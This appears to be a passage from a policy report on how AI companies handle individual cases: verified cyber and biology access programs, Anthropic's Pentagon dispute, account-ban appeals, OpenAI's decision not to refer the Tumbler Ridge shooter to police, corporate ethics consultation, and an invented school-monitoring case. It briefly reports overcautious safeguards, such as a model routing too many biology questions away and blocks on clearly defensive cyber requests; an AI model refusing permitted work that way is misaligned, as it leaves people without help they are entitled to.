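| Typical work | Analyzing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Attacking systems with the owner's permission | Testing power grids, flight systems or bank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

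The firm would need Red Team Access. It could qualify by showing, for example, a recognized testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm with no such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certifications, and a redacted report or client reference from the past year. It must also attest to security measures such as staff background checks.

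Approval would cover only the firm's own systems. To work for clients, the firm would have to apply again and describe who operates the model and what the clients receive. Clients could get a finished report but could not use the model themselves. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in about a week.

A reviewer can check most of these requirements, like those for a license, without deciding any ethical question. But Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application in depth with the US government.

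Some of the criteria call for judgment. In October 2026 Anthropic listed general reasons why an organization might not qualify, including the legal environment where it operates, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and serving mainly military, intelligence or police customers. An honest firm could fail because of the country it operates in, and a better application wouldn't help.

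Anthropic promises to email applicants a decision or a request for more information, but it doesn't promise an explanation. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic recommends doing so if the circumstances have changed or the evidence is stronger. The program's public guide describes no appeal to a different reviewer. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

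Approved customers can also contest a block that seems mistaken, using a form that Anthropic (2026) offered in a September 2026 email to a member of the program. Staff review the block and use the feedback to adjust the safeguards. This review is closer to a hospital consultation than the application is, because someone looks at one task while the customer still wants to do it.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* is a similar program. In mid-2026 it had a general level for defensive work and a more restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for jobs such as authorized penetration tests. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." The last criterion probably favors well-known companies over lone researchers. No contract or purchase guarantees access to the restricted model. OpenAI can also end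 a customer's access at its sole discretion and without a refund, under the terms in the Japanese application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*.

OpenAI tells approved users to contact its support staff if the model blocks a clearly defensive request. Support may be less useful to people who were never admitted to the program. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the identity check but still being refused. Support staff reportedly said they had no way to escalate the case. The researcher had joined Anthropic's program without trouble. One complaint can't show how often this happens, and neither company's guide to its program gives the number of applicants or refusals.

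Anthropic runs a parallel Life Sciences Verification Program with its own eligibility criteria. Many people who run into biology safeguards only want to understand a blood test and would never apply to such a program. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the safeguards on one of its models, Claude Fable 5, which had been passing too many biology questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change cut switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. Correcting an overly broad safeguard helps far more people than granting exceptions one at a time.

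### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic's usage policy also lets it tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if, "in Anthropic's judgment," the contract and safeguards adequately limit the potential harm. The policy doesn't specify who makes that judgment or commit Anthropic to publishing the exceptions.

In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described one set of exceptions, which let carefully selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns. The bans on designing or using weapons, censorship, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations remained. By January 2026, however, the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern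 District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The 2024 announcement does not mention these permissions.

The court order comes from a dispute over the restrictions Anthropic kept. In the fall of 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March.

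On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth later designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

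Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. He also pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A surveillance use could therefore be legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. He accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

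The government argues that commanders who answer to an elected president should decide how to use a lawful military tool. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that this authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company," as WFMD reported. Thayer (2026), writing for a pro-Trump policy group in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department, arguing that commanders face real uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over some lawful uses.

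Legality is a weak safeguard if legislators haven't considered what the technology makes possible, but Anthropic's executives have no public mandate to set limits in their place. The department could have resolved that disagreement by buying from someone else. Two courts, applying different laws, have reached different results on whether it could also penalize Anthropic.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she set aside one of the two designations. Her order records that the usage limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used its model.

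On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, the majority saw a risk in Anthropic's power to shape each new version of Claude through training, whatever the company's motives. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate sabotage, not with a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

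On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse still expected the court to agree, based on three earlier cases in which it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation stands in the meantime. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

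The dispute matters for case-by-case review because, in justifying the designation, Michael cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record link this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding.

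An ethics consultant has to ask how someone intends to use a treatment or a tool. In this case, a customer treated such a question as evidence that it couldn't trust the supplier. Amodei stressed that Anthropic had never tried to limit the military's use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner." The two sides disagreed about general limits, which they could write into a contract beforehand, but neither wanted the company to judge individual operations.

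### Bans and appeals

Anthropic also decides which users to ban. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025. In the same period, banned users filed about 52,000 appeals, and the company overturned about 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the number of appeals and one in every 850 bans.

Anthropic's appeals process is adjudication rather than consultation, since its Safeguards Team enforces existing rules. OpenAI and Google also let people appeal when they lose an account. Anthropic's figures don't show whether the person who hears an appeal is independent of the team that imposed the ban, or how much explanation the user gets. EU law requires Anthropic to publish further reports on how it handles complaints for some features of Claude.ai.

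The 3% figure is consistent with very different error rates, so it doesn't show that Anthropic rarely bans anyone by mistake. If 0.2% of the bans were mistaken, that would be 2,900 accounts, and the 1,700 successful appeals would have corrected more than half of the mistakes. If 2% were mistaken, that would be 29,000 accounts, and the same 1,700 appeals would have corrected only about 6% of them.

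The success rate also depends on who appeals. A student who loses a free account might open one with another company, while someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts might appeal every ban automatically. The rate would also be low if a hurried reviewer upheld nearly every ban. To measure accuracy, Anthropic could have people who don't know the original outcome recheck a random sample of bans and rejected appeals.

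Even an accurate error rate would reveal little about borderline uses, because many of the bans probably involve spam or people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, and those are seldom hard cases.

### When to tell the police

Some users may endanger others, like the man in the invented case who seems to be looking for his former partner. In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to report a real user to the police.

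OpenAI's automated system flagged a user in British Columbia who had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it, The Decoder reported. The company banned the account. On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local school before taking her own life, according to DW. Police put the number of injured at about 25, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted investigators only after the attack, as police confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

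OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that human reviewers had considered both whether the user broke its rules and whether to refer her to the police. Based on what they could see, they found no "credible and imminent planning." The company's general test was whether there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It also worried about referring people too often. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, cites the company's statement that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person.

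That worry is reasonable. Many people write violent fiction or say alarming things they don't mean. The right account is easy to pick out afterwards, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar ones it saw that summer.

The requirement that the danger be imminent is harder to defend. The attack came eight months after the ban, so it was not imminent on the day of the decision, however serious the risk. Management may have applied the rule correctly and still made the wrong decision, because the rule didn't allow for a danger that could take months to develop. Local police might also have known things about the user that OpenAI didn't, which is a reason to tell them before the evidence is conclusive.

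OpenAI has since told the Canadian government that it would adjust its threshold so that similar cases lead to a referral, set up direct contacts with the police, and get better at detecting people who return after a ban, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. The shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police named her. OpenAI wrote in a letter, quoted in *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, that it "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it discovered it today. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, and the premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient."

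A lower threshold should catch more people who are dangerous, but it will also send the police to more people who are harmless. To judge whether OpenAI has found a better balance, outsiders would need to know how many users it refers and how often the police find a real threat. They would also need to know what happens to users it bans but doesn't refer, since the second account shows that a ban may not stop someone from using ChatGPT.

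OpenAI's discussion in June 2025 was much like a hospital ethics consultation. One user's messages worried the staff, who discussed them while there was still time to act, and managers made the decision. But a hospital consultant could have spoken to the patient and her family, or asked a psychiatrist to see her. OpenAI's employees had only the user's messages, and nobody in the discussion represented the people she might harm.

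### Google's changing principles

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The company then adopted unusually explicit principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it replaced them with principles that don't list forbidden applications. Google now promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two Google leaders announced the change. They argued that democracies should lead AI development and promised to assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweigh its risks.

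Under the old principles, a reviewer could reject a targeting system by citing a rule. Reviewers now have to weigh each case, which allows sensible exceptions but also makes it harder to resist a colleague who wants to close a sale.

Google Cloud has described separate reviews for new AI products and for early customer deals that involve custom work. Reuters reported in 2021 that it had considered helping a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend money to, but turned the project down after weeks of internal discussion because the system might perpetuate racial and gender bias. Google's review is similar to Microsoft's review of a customer's plans, although Microsoft has published much more about its procedure. The lending case predates the 2025 principles, so it is a poor guide to how Google would decide the same request now.

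Google's list of prohibited uses for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, allows for exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. The history museum that wants a simulated propagandist could reasonably cite education. But the list includes no procedure for requesting an exception, so the curator would have to guess whether the exhibit qualifies or find someone at Google to ask.

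### Licensing, adjudication or advice?

The table compares the routes by which these companies decide individual cases.

| | Who starts it? | Who decides? | Main test | Can the person affected contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified access (Anthropic, OpenAI) | The customer | Company reviewers, sometimes with the US government | Identity, purpose and security | By reapplying or contacting support |
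| Government exceptions (Anthropic) | The agency or the company | Anthropic, in negotiation with the agency | Whether contract terms and safeguards limit the harm | The agency can negotiate; the public cannot |
| Account bans (Anthropic) | Company monitoring | The Safeguards Team | Whether the user broke a rule | Yes, by appeal to the company |
| Police referral (OpenAI, 2025) | An automated flag | Managers, after staff discussion | Credible and imminent risk of serious harm | No public procedure |
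| Custom deals (Google Cloud) | A proposed deal | Internal reviewers | Google's AI principles | No public procedure |

Verified access is a form of licensing, and it suits requests that depend on whether the applicant is trustworthy. A hospital-style conversation would add little to a check on a testing firm's accreditation. The conversation might help with an unusual applicant who meets none of the listed requirements, such as a retired engineer who wants to test the controls of a dam that her town relies on. Anthropic tells applicants that the evidence they prepare doesn't guarantee approval, but it doesn't publicly explain how it treats a good case that falls outside its categories.

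AI companies and government agencies negotiate exceptions as contracts. Both sides have lawyers and can refuse the deal, but the people whom an agency might watch or target take no part. They have to rely on the company to maintain a limit that it may be unable to enforce, and they usually can't read the terms. In the Pentagon dispute, much of the detail became public only because Anthropic sued.

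OpenAI's discussion about the user in British Columbia and Google's review of the lending project most closely resemble ethics consultation. Journalists made both cases public, but outsiders can't tell whether such discussions are routine, who attends them, whether anyone records the reasons, or how often managers reject the advice.

The clinics would probably find no route that fits. They don't need looser safeguards, so verified access wouldn't help, and they haven't broken a rule. Anthropic's policy sets out what a qualified person must do, but it doesn't settle whether a nurse's quick look at the list is enough.

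## Has ethics consultation worked in companies and for technology?

The rural clinics want to ask someone whether their plan is acceptable before they carry it out. Scientists at more than 40 research institutions in the US and Canada can do that, as can staff at the drug companies Eli Lilly and Roche. These services come closest to a test of ethics consultation outside patient care. Lilly's experience suggests that employees will use such a service if it is quick and easy to reach, but nobody has shown that it improves decisions. Most ethics consultation services for AI are still proposals.

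### Advice for scientists

A research ethics consultation service advises scientists who want help with an ethical question in their work. Unlike an institutional review board, it can't approve or stop a study. A scientist might ask how to design a trial before she submits it to the board, or how to handle a disagreement within her team. The board can also ask for advice on an unusual study.

A few US institutions started research ethics consultation services in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Interest grew in 2005, when institutions applying for large federal research grants offered to create a service to show their commitment to ethics. By 2010, 33 of the 46 institutions with these grants had one, but more than half of the services surveyed had handled no cases in the previous year. Some institutions may have created a service mainly to help win the grant.

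*Current landscape of research ethics consultation services* (Taylor, Porter and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 repeat of the survey. It found 53 services in the US and four in Canada, and 43 gave details of their work. Only four of these had gone a year without a case, but almost two-thirds had handled fewer than ten, far fewer than the clinical service at a typical large hospital handles.

Scientists asked most often about study design, followed by informed consent. Some of the demand may be for help with rules rather than ethics. *Research ethics consultation* (Yanagawa, Katashima and colleagues, 2018) found that 74 of 125 consultations over five years at a Japanese university hospital were mainly about whether a study complied with guidance and regulations.

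The US and Canadian services know little about their own effects. Only 28% evaluated their work, mostly by asking users if they were satisfied. Two tracked outcomes, counting the studies that won a review board's approval or a grant after a consultation. Scientists care about both, but neither shows that the people in a study were better protected. Two respondents suggested a randomized trial to test whether getting advice before review makes approval more likely. Each service handles so few cases that many would have to take part.

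### Why scientists seldom ask

Many scientists don't think their work raises ethical questions. McCormick, Boyce and Cho (2009), in *Biomedical Scientists' Perceptions of Ethical and Social Implications*, surveyed 856 researchers at seven US universities. About 41% said their research had never raised an ethical or societal question, and 53% didn't expect their current or planned work to raise one. Half thought a consultation service would be at least moderately useful to researchers at their institution, but only 36% thought it would be that useful to them personally. Just 8% had ever discussed such issues with a bioethicist.

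Others are afraid to ask. One junior researcher told McCormick and colleagues in an interview that going to a consultant could mean "trouble with my boss." Faculty members were 34% of the survey's respondents but 47% of those willing to take a concern to a bioethicist. The people with the least power in a laboratory may therefore be the least likely to use the service, even though they do much of the work and may see problems first.

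Taylor and colleagues suggest other reasons for the low numbers. Scientists may have learned enough from earlier consultations, or hospital ethics services may be taking some of the cases. The services surveyed may also be too small to handle more, since almost half have only one or two consultants. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so a low number of consultations could mean that a university's scientists need little help or that they need help and aren't getting it.

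### How Eli Lilly handles a question

Lilly has had a bioethics committee since 1999, but it handled no more than five cases a year until 2008. That year the company created its first full-time bioethics post. In 2009 it began publicizing the service and divided consultations into four tiers, so that simple questions no longer went to a committee. Van Campen, Allen and colleagues (2015), in *A Pharmaceutical Bioethics Consultation Service*, report that the number of consultations rose from five in 2008 to 51 in 2013, for a total of 189.

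| Tier | Type of question | Who answers it | Share of cases, 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Existing guidance is enough | One staff or committee member | 37% |
| 1 | Existing guidance leaves a gap, but the issue is fairly narrow | Bioethics staff with the committee's chair or vice-chair | 47% |
| 2 | The issue is broad or has a large impact | Bioethics staff and relevant internal committee members | 11% |
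| 3 | The issue is especially complex or needs an outside view | The full committee, including two academic bioethicists | 6% |

In Lilly's hypothetical example, a team is testing an adult antidepressant on children aged 7 to 11, some of whom will get a placebo. Recruitment in the US and France is slow, so the team considers adding sites in Indonesia to meet its deadlines with regulators. The consultants would have to consider whether the placebo is justified and whether the Indonesian children could keep taking the drug after the trial. Those children, like the patients of the rural clinics, would not take part in the discussion.

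Actual requests were most often about informed consent. The next most common were about ending a trial early, where staff wanted to know what the company owed people who had already taken part. In about half of the 2013 requests, staff asked only whether something was ethical. In the rest, they asked wholly or partly how to do it ethically, which takes a conversation to answer rather than the yes or no an upfront review board can give.

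Lilly's staff credit the tiers with cutting the average time to give advice from 35 days in 2008 to seven in 2013, but that comparison overstates the improvement. One of the five cases in 2008 took 122 days, and without it the average would have been two weeks at most. Also, 45% of cases in 2013 were simple Tier 0 questions, which Lilly had not recorded separately before 2010. Still, the 17 cases in 2009 took an average of 23 days, so the service probably did become faster.

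Lilly sent 129 surveys to users of its ethics consultations and got 40 back. Of those 40 respondents, 29 said their team had followed the advice completely and nine said partially. None reported ignoring it, but teams that ignored the advice might have been less inclined to reply. Lilly did not otherwise check what happened after a consultation.

Three Lilly employees and one retiree wrote this account. All four owned shares in the company, and they acknowledge the risk of bias. An outside observer's account on the website Mad in America confirms the basic arrangement. Anyone in Lilly's research division could ask a question, an in-house bioethicist decided who should answer it, and the full committee met every three or four months. The outside account doesn't provide an independent check on the quality of the advice.

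Eli Lilly still offers bioethics consultations, according to its *Bioethics* page, updated in July 2026. The company publishes its general positions on subjects such as the use of placebos. Van Campen and colleagues published the topics of past consultations but not the questions or the advice, so outsiders can't see how the company applied its positions to a difficult trial.

### Commercial pressure

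Good advice can delay a drug or make its development more expensive. Lilly therefore keeps its bioethics staff separate from the teams that develop drugs and has the bioethics staff report through the chief medical officer. Anyone involved in a project must stay out of consultations about it. If a consultation turns into a dispute, senior leaders resolve it. These rules protect the consultants from a project manager who wants a particular answer, but not from senior executives, who must also consider profit.

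Van Campen and colleagues see an advantage in ethics consultants having no power to stop a project. Teams come because they want help, and the conversation stays friendly because nobody has to follow the advice. That is plausible, but it also means a team determined to go ahead has little reason to come.

Lilly's paid outside advisers have also drawn criticism. In the blog post *Pharma Issues at the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities Annual Meeting* (2013), a bioethicist describes a panel at which two prominent academics defended their work for the company. They said the advisory committee had dealt only with the ethics of research on people, not Lilly's business conduct. A Lilly executive said the program might take up wider questions in a few years, but the staff who could do this were busy complying with a corporate integrity agreement with the US Department of Justice. The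 bioethicist found it absurd that a company was too busy carrying out a legal settlement about its conduct to think more broadly about ethics.

The blogger worried more about the academics than about Lilly's in-house bioethicist, because everyone knows she works for Lilly, while the academics considered themselves independent. The limited agenda seems a more serious problem than the academics' fees. Consultants can give honest advice on every question they receive and still never see the decisions that matter most to the company's profits. Van Campen and colleagues describe a somewhat wider range, including occasional questions about public policy and investor relations, but research and development remained the main focus.

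Roche has a similar service for employees who face "gray areas" in clinical research. They can raise a problem early and get what the company calls independent advice from its Scientific Ethics Advisory Group. Roche's head of bioethics, Katrina Bramstedt, chairs the group. Lilly adapted its tiers from a system that Roche described publicly. According to an editorial in the Journal of Hospital Ethics (2026), the Roche employees who wrote for that issue receive a salary from the company and own its stock. The editor, Evan DeRenzo, once advised Johnson & Johnson and wants ethicists to work with industry, but perhaps not for long, in case they develop "golden handcuffs."

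Some of Roche's consultations involve moral distress among scientists. Bramstedt and Liu (2024) explain in *Signs, Symptoms, and Situations of Moral Distress* that the company based its own definition of moral distress on its experience with consultations.

Roche publishes more about misconduct than about its ethics advice. According to its *code of conduct* page, the company received 614 reports through its channels for reporting wrongdoing in 2025 and ended 70 employment contracts as a result. On its ethical standards page, Roche says only that the advisory group offers "advice and counsel," without giving figures or examples.

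### What has anyone tried for technology?

People have proposed several ways to bring ethics consultation to AI and other technology, but have tried only a few.

| | Who gives the advice? | When? | Tried or proposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology ethics committee | A hospital committee | Mainly before the hospital adopts a tool | Proposed |
| Clinical ethics consultation adapted to AI | Hospital ethicists | When an AI tool causes a problem in a patient's care | Proposed, with invented cases |
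| Embedded ethics | An ethicist who works with the development team | Throughout development | Tried in genomics |
| Ethics as a service | An outside ethics board | During development and after release | Partly tried with start-ups |

Alan Cossitt, a hospital chaplain who also built one of the first commercial neural networks, proposes a technology ethics committee in The Hastings Center's *Why Health Care Organizations Need Technology Ethics Committees*. It would work alongside the clinical ethics committee and ask, for example, whether a hospital that can legally track its staff's movements should do so. Most of its questions would concern a tool's use across the whole hospital, so its work would resemble that of a policy or purchasing committee more than a consultation about one patient.

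*More Process, Less Principles* proposes that patients and caregivers take part in such decisions. In its example, a nursing home is considering companion robots, and some staff fear that residents will lose human contact. At present, doctors or administrators usually find a product, and committees then check its safety, quality, cost and data security. These checks may not reveal whether a lonely resident wants a robot. Under the proposal, residents would help weigh the options, while medical staff and administrators would remain responsible for the decision.

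*Growing Demand for Ethics Expertise to Evaluate AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports that ethicists were still arguing for a role in these choices in September 2025. In one example of where they might help, two-thirds of applicants to a US program for AI research on aging planned extra protections for people who might be unable to consent, but few explained how they would identify those people. An ethicist could have pointed out this gap in a short conversation.

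Collins, Bhatia and Fanning wrote the main article on adapting hospital consultation to AI, *Adapting clinical ethics consultations to address ethical issues of artificial intelligence* (2025). In Kusterbeck (2025), *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults*, Collins says they looked for ethics consultations involving AI and found none, although their institutions had "a fair amount" of AI in place, so they invented cases. In one, an AI tool recommends holding a patient in psychiatric care because of a high suicide risk, but the patient's doctor disagrees. Hospital policy leaves the decision to the doctor, who fears being held liable if the tool turns out to be right.

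The lack of real cases might mean that AI rarely causes ethical conflict in hospitals, but Collins suspects that problems may be arising without reaching a consultant. A doctor who distrusts a tool's output might call the IT department or ignore the tool. Collins also wants ethicists to learn how to judge the data behind a tool and how their hospital approved it, so that they recognize these problems when they arrive.

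In embedded ethics, an ethicist joins a development team at the start and meets its members regularly instead of waiting for a request, because a team that calls for help only when it notices a problem will overlook others. The ethicist Jeantine Lunshof worked this way for years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, where she attended laboratory meetings and helped draft research protocols. The approach is expensive, and an ethicist who shares a team's successes for years may come to see its project as the team does. An AI company could place an ethicist in each product team but could hardly place one with every customer.

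Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a service*, propose a more distant adviser. They argue that written principles are too vague to guide engineers and that checklists and software tools don't solve this problem. A developer can choose whichever measure of fairness makes the product look best, or complete a checklist once and forget about it. They want developers to reconsider a product's ethics when deciding what to build, while building it and after people start using it.

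Digital Catapult, a London organization that works with start-ups, had already put part of this into practice. It gave AI start-ups a set of principles, questions and technical tools, along with consultations with members of an ethics board independent of the start-ups. Board members needed access to the start-ups' documents, data and code, if necessary under confidentiality agreements. This could suit an AI company that wants outside reviewers without publishing its secrets. However, Morley and colleagues present no evidence that the start-ups' products improved. One of these researchers also chaired Digital Catapult's ethics board, and three were Digital Catapult employees.

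### What makes people ask?

People use these services more when asking is part of their normal routine. In 2016 the Gemelli hospital in Rome began taking ethics requests through the same computer system as requests for other specialists, and Masilla and colleagues report that the number of ethics requests increased. In a US hospital survey, *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, a third of the advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) who had never requested a consultation didn't know the service existed, and 28% didn't know how to contact it. At most 10% of staff replied, so the exact figures are uncertain. Research ethics services may have a similar problem, because 72% of them receive requests mainly through personal contact with a consultant, which is less convenient for new staff who don't know one.

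Speed probably matters too, especially to a team with a deadline. Lilly aims to acknowledge requests within two business days and can answer simple ones the same day. Its staff think a full committee intimidates people, and cite a hospital where requests rose after individual consultants replaced the committee as the usual first contact. But Lilly introduced its tiers, publicity and written reports at about the same time, so nobody can tell which of them increased requests.

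Employees who request a consultation also need protection. Lilly keeps consultations confidential and forbids retaliation against employees who report ethical concerns. But a consultant who learns of a violation of the law or company policy must report it. This exception to confidentiality is reasonable, but it could deter an engineer who suspects her own team has broken a rule. A separate reporting line may help reassure her. Van Campen and colleagues stress that bioethics at Lilly was distinct from the division that investigates misconduct, although an undated company page, Eli Lilly's *Research Ethics*, places it within "Global Ethics and Compliance."

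Finally, someone with authority has to want the advice. The drug company SmithKline Beecham had the first bioethics committee in the private sector, but according to the observer on Mad in America, the company was unwilling to change much in its own research. The main benefit was an exchange of views with prominent scholars. At universities, a sponsor's money can start a service, but the institution has to keep it going. External funding supported almost all research ethics services surveyed in 2010 but only 55% in 2021, partly because the later survey included institutions without the federal grants.

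Even a service that met all these conditions might not be open to the people a decision affects. Half of the university services in Taylor and colleagues' survey accept requests from research participants or their families, but Lilly and Roche designed theirs for employees. If an AI company copied the drug companies, the clinics and their patients would need someone inside the company to request a consultation for them.

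## How would an AI consultation service handle a hard case?

An AI company could use most of the hospital consultant's method, from clarifying the request to checking later whether anyone followed the plan. But it would have to change the arrangements around it, because AI cases differ from hospital cases in several ways.

A hospital consultation concerns one patient, while an AI company's decision about one customer can affect millions of people. For example, *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026) reports that Gaggle, a product that scans students' writing for signs of self-harm or violence, covers more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 US school districts. At that scale, waiting for an uneasy employee to ask for advice is too risky, so certain requests need to trigger a consultation automatically, such as any use that affects children's health or could lead to a police visit. Careful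 review would also take little time relative to the number of people affected. Even 200 hours spent on a product like Gaggle would come to about an eighth of a second per student.

The people at risk are usually absent, so AI reviewers would have to find others who can speak for them, and probably pay those people for their time. Outsiders, such as a student or a patients' group, also need the right to request a review of a use that is already running. They can't complain about a use they have never heard of, so the company would have to publish a list of the sensitive uses it has approved.

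Customers may hide or misdescribe what they want a model for, and the company may have promised not to read their data. Reviewers can still ask for documents that customers need anyway, such as their contracts, settings and instructions to staff. The company can then allow access only for the approved purpose, as far as the technology allows.

The company also earns money when it approves a request, which puts pressure on reviewers to approve it. To help them resist that pressure, reviewers should report to someone outside sales, and at least one should not work for the company. Managers could still reject the reviewers' advice, but they would have to give the company's board written reasons.

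Finally, a deployment may run for years while the model, the customer's staff and the purpose all change. Approval should therefore come with conditions and expire on a set date unless the reviewers renew it.

### A request from a school district

The following case is invented, but the research and news reports in it are real. A school district with 10,000 students asks an AI company for a model that would read everything students write on their school accounts and flag students at risk of suicide. The company's rules encourage uses that protect children but forbid secret monitoring, and the district hasn't decided how much to tell its students. The company's account manager wants to approve the request. Because it involves children's health, the request triggers a review by the consultation service, and the district gets no access to the model until the review is over.

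Three people take the case: an ethics consultant, an engineer who tests the company's models, and a psychiatrist from outside the company who treats adolescents. They ask whether it is ethically justifiable to read every student's messages to find the few in danger, given how often the model will be wrong and what the district will do after an alert.

The engineer starts with the model's accuracy. In tests on one semester of messages, it flagged 80% of the students at risk (its sensitivity) and passed over 98% of the others (its specificity). If 50 of the district's students are at risk, the model will flag 40 of them and miss 10. It will also flag 2% of the other 9,950 students, or 199. Only 40 of the 239 flagged students, about one in six, will be at risk.

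That figure depends on the district's guess that 50 students are at risk. If there were 200, about 45% of the model's flags would be correct. The period the error rate covers matters even more. Over a semester, 239 flags come to about 13 a week, which the district's four counselors could handle. If the 2% error rate had applied to each day's messages, they would have faced about 199 false alerts a day.

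Existing products provide little evidence that such monitoring works. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, studied the websites of 14 companies that monitor students and noted a lack of research on whether the technology works. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* reports that nobody has independently validated the alerts from a popular app for parents, because its algorithm is proprietary. GoGuardian (2025), which sells monitoring software to schools, cites a study that links its product to a 26% lower youth suicide rate. The reviewers would want to know whether the places that bought it also had more counselors.

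The best figures on false alarms come from a public records request reported in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials dismissed almost two-thirds of them, including over 200 about homework. The remaining third or so can't be compared directly with the figure of one right in six, because the alerts covered problems besides suicide, and an alert that officials took seriously did not necessarily involve a student in danger. Officials there also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

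### What happens after an alert?

The harm from a false alert depends on who responds to it. Lurye found that nearly 500 alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. In Tennessee, Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old girl's offensive joke in a chat with classmates. Police arrested her that morning, and her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had misused the product, which he intended to let adults step in before a problem reached the police.

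The superintendent tells the reviewers that only principals and counselors will receive alerts. But the draft settings also send every alert to the school's police officer, and they include categories for drugs and "disruption." He says his staff copied the settings from an older product. That may well be true, but the reviewers need him to change the settings whether or not he was hiding anything.

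They also interview two counselors, four students and three parents, recruited through a local mental health charity so that the district can't choose them. A father whose son died by suicide says he would have accepted any number of false alarms for one more chance to help him. A girl whom police once took to the hospital says the police car frightened her so much that she stopped telling anyone how she felt. A gay student worries that an alert could reveal his sexuality to his parents. O'Daffer and colleagues list outing students as a possible harm of automated monitoring, along with more false alerts about Black students. The American Academy of Pediatrics also warns of bias in the algorithms and in how schools respond to them.

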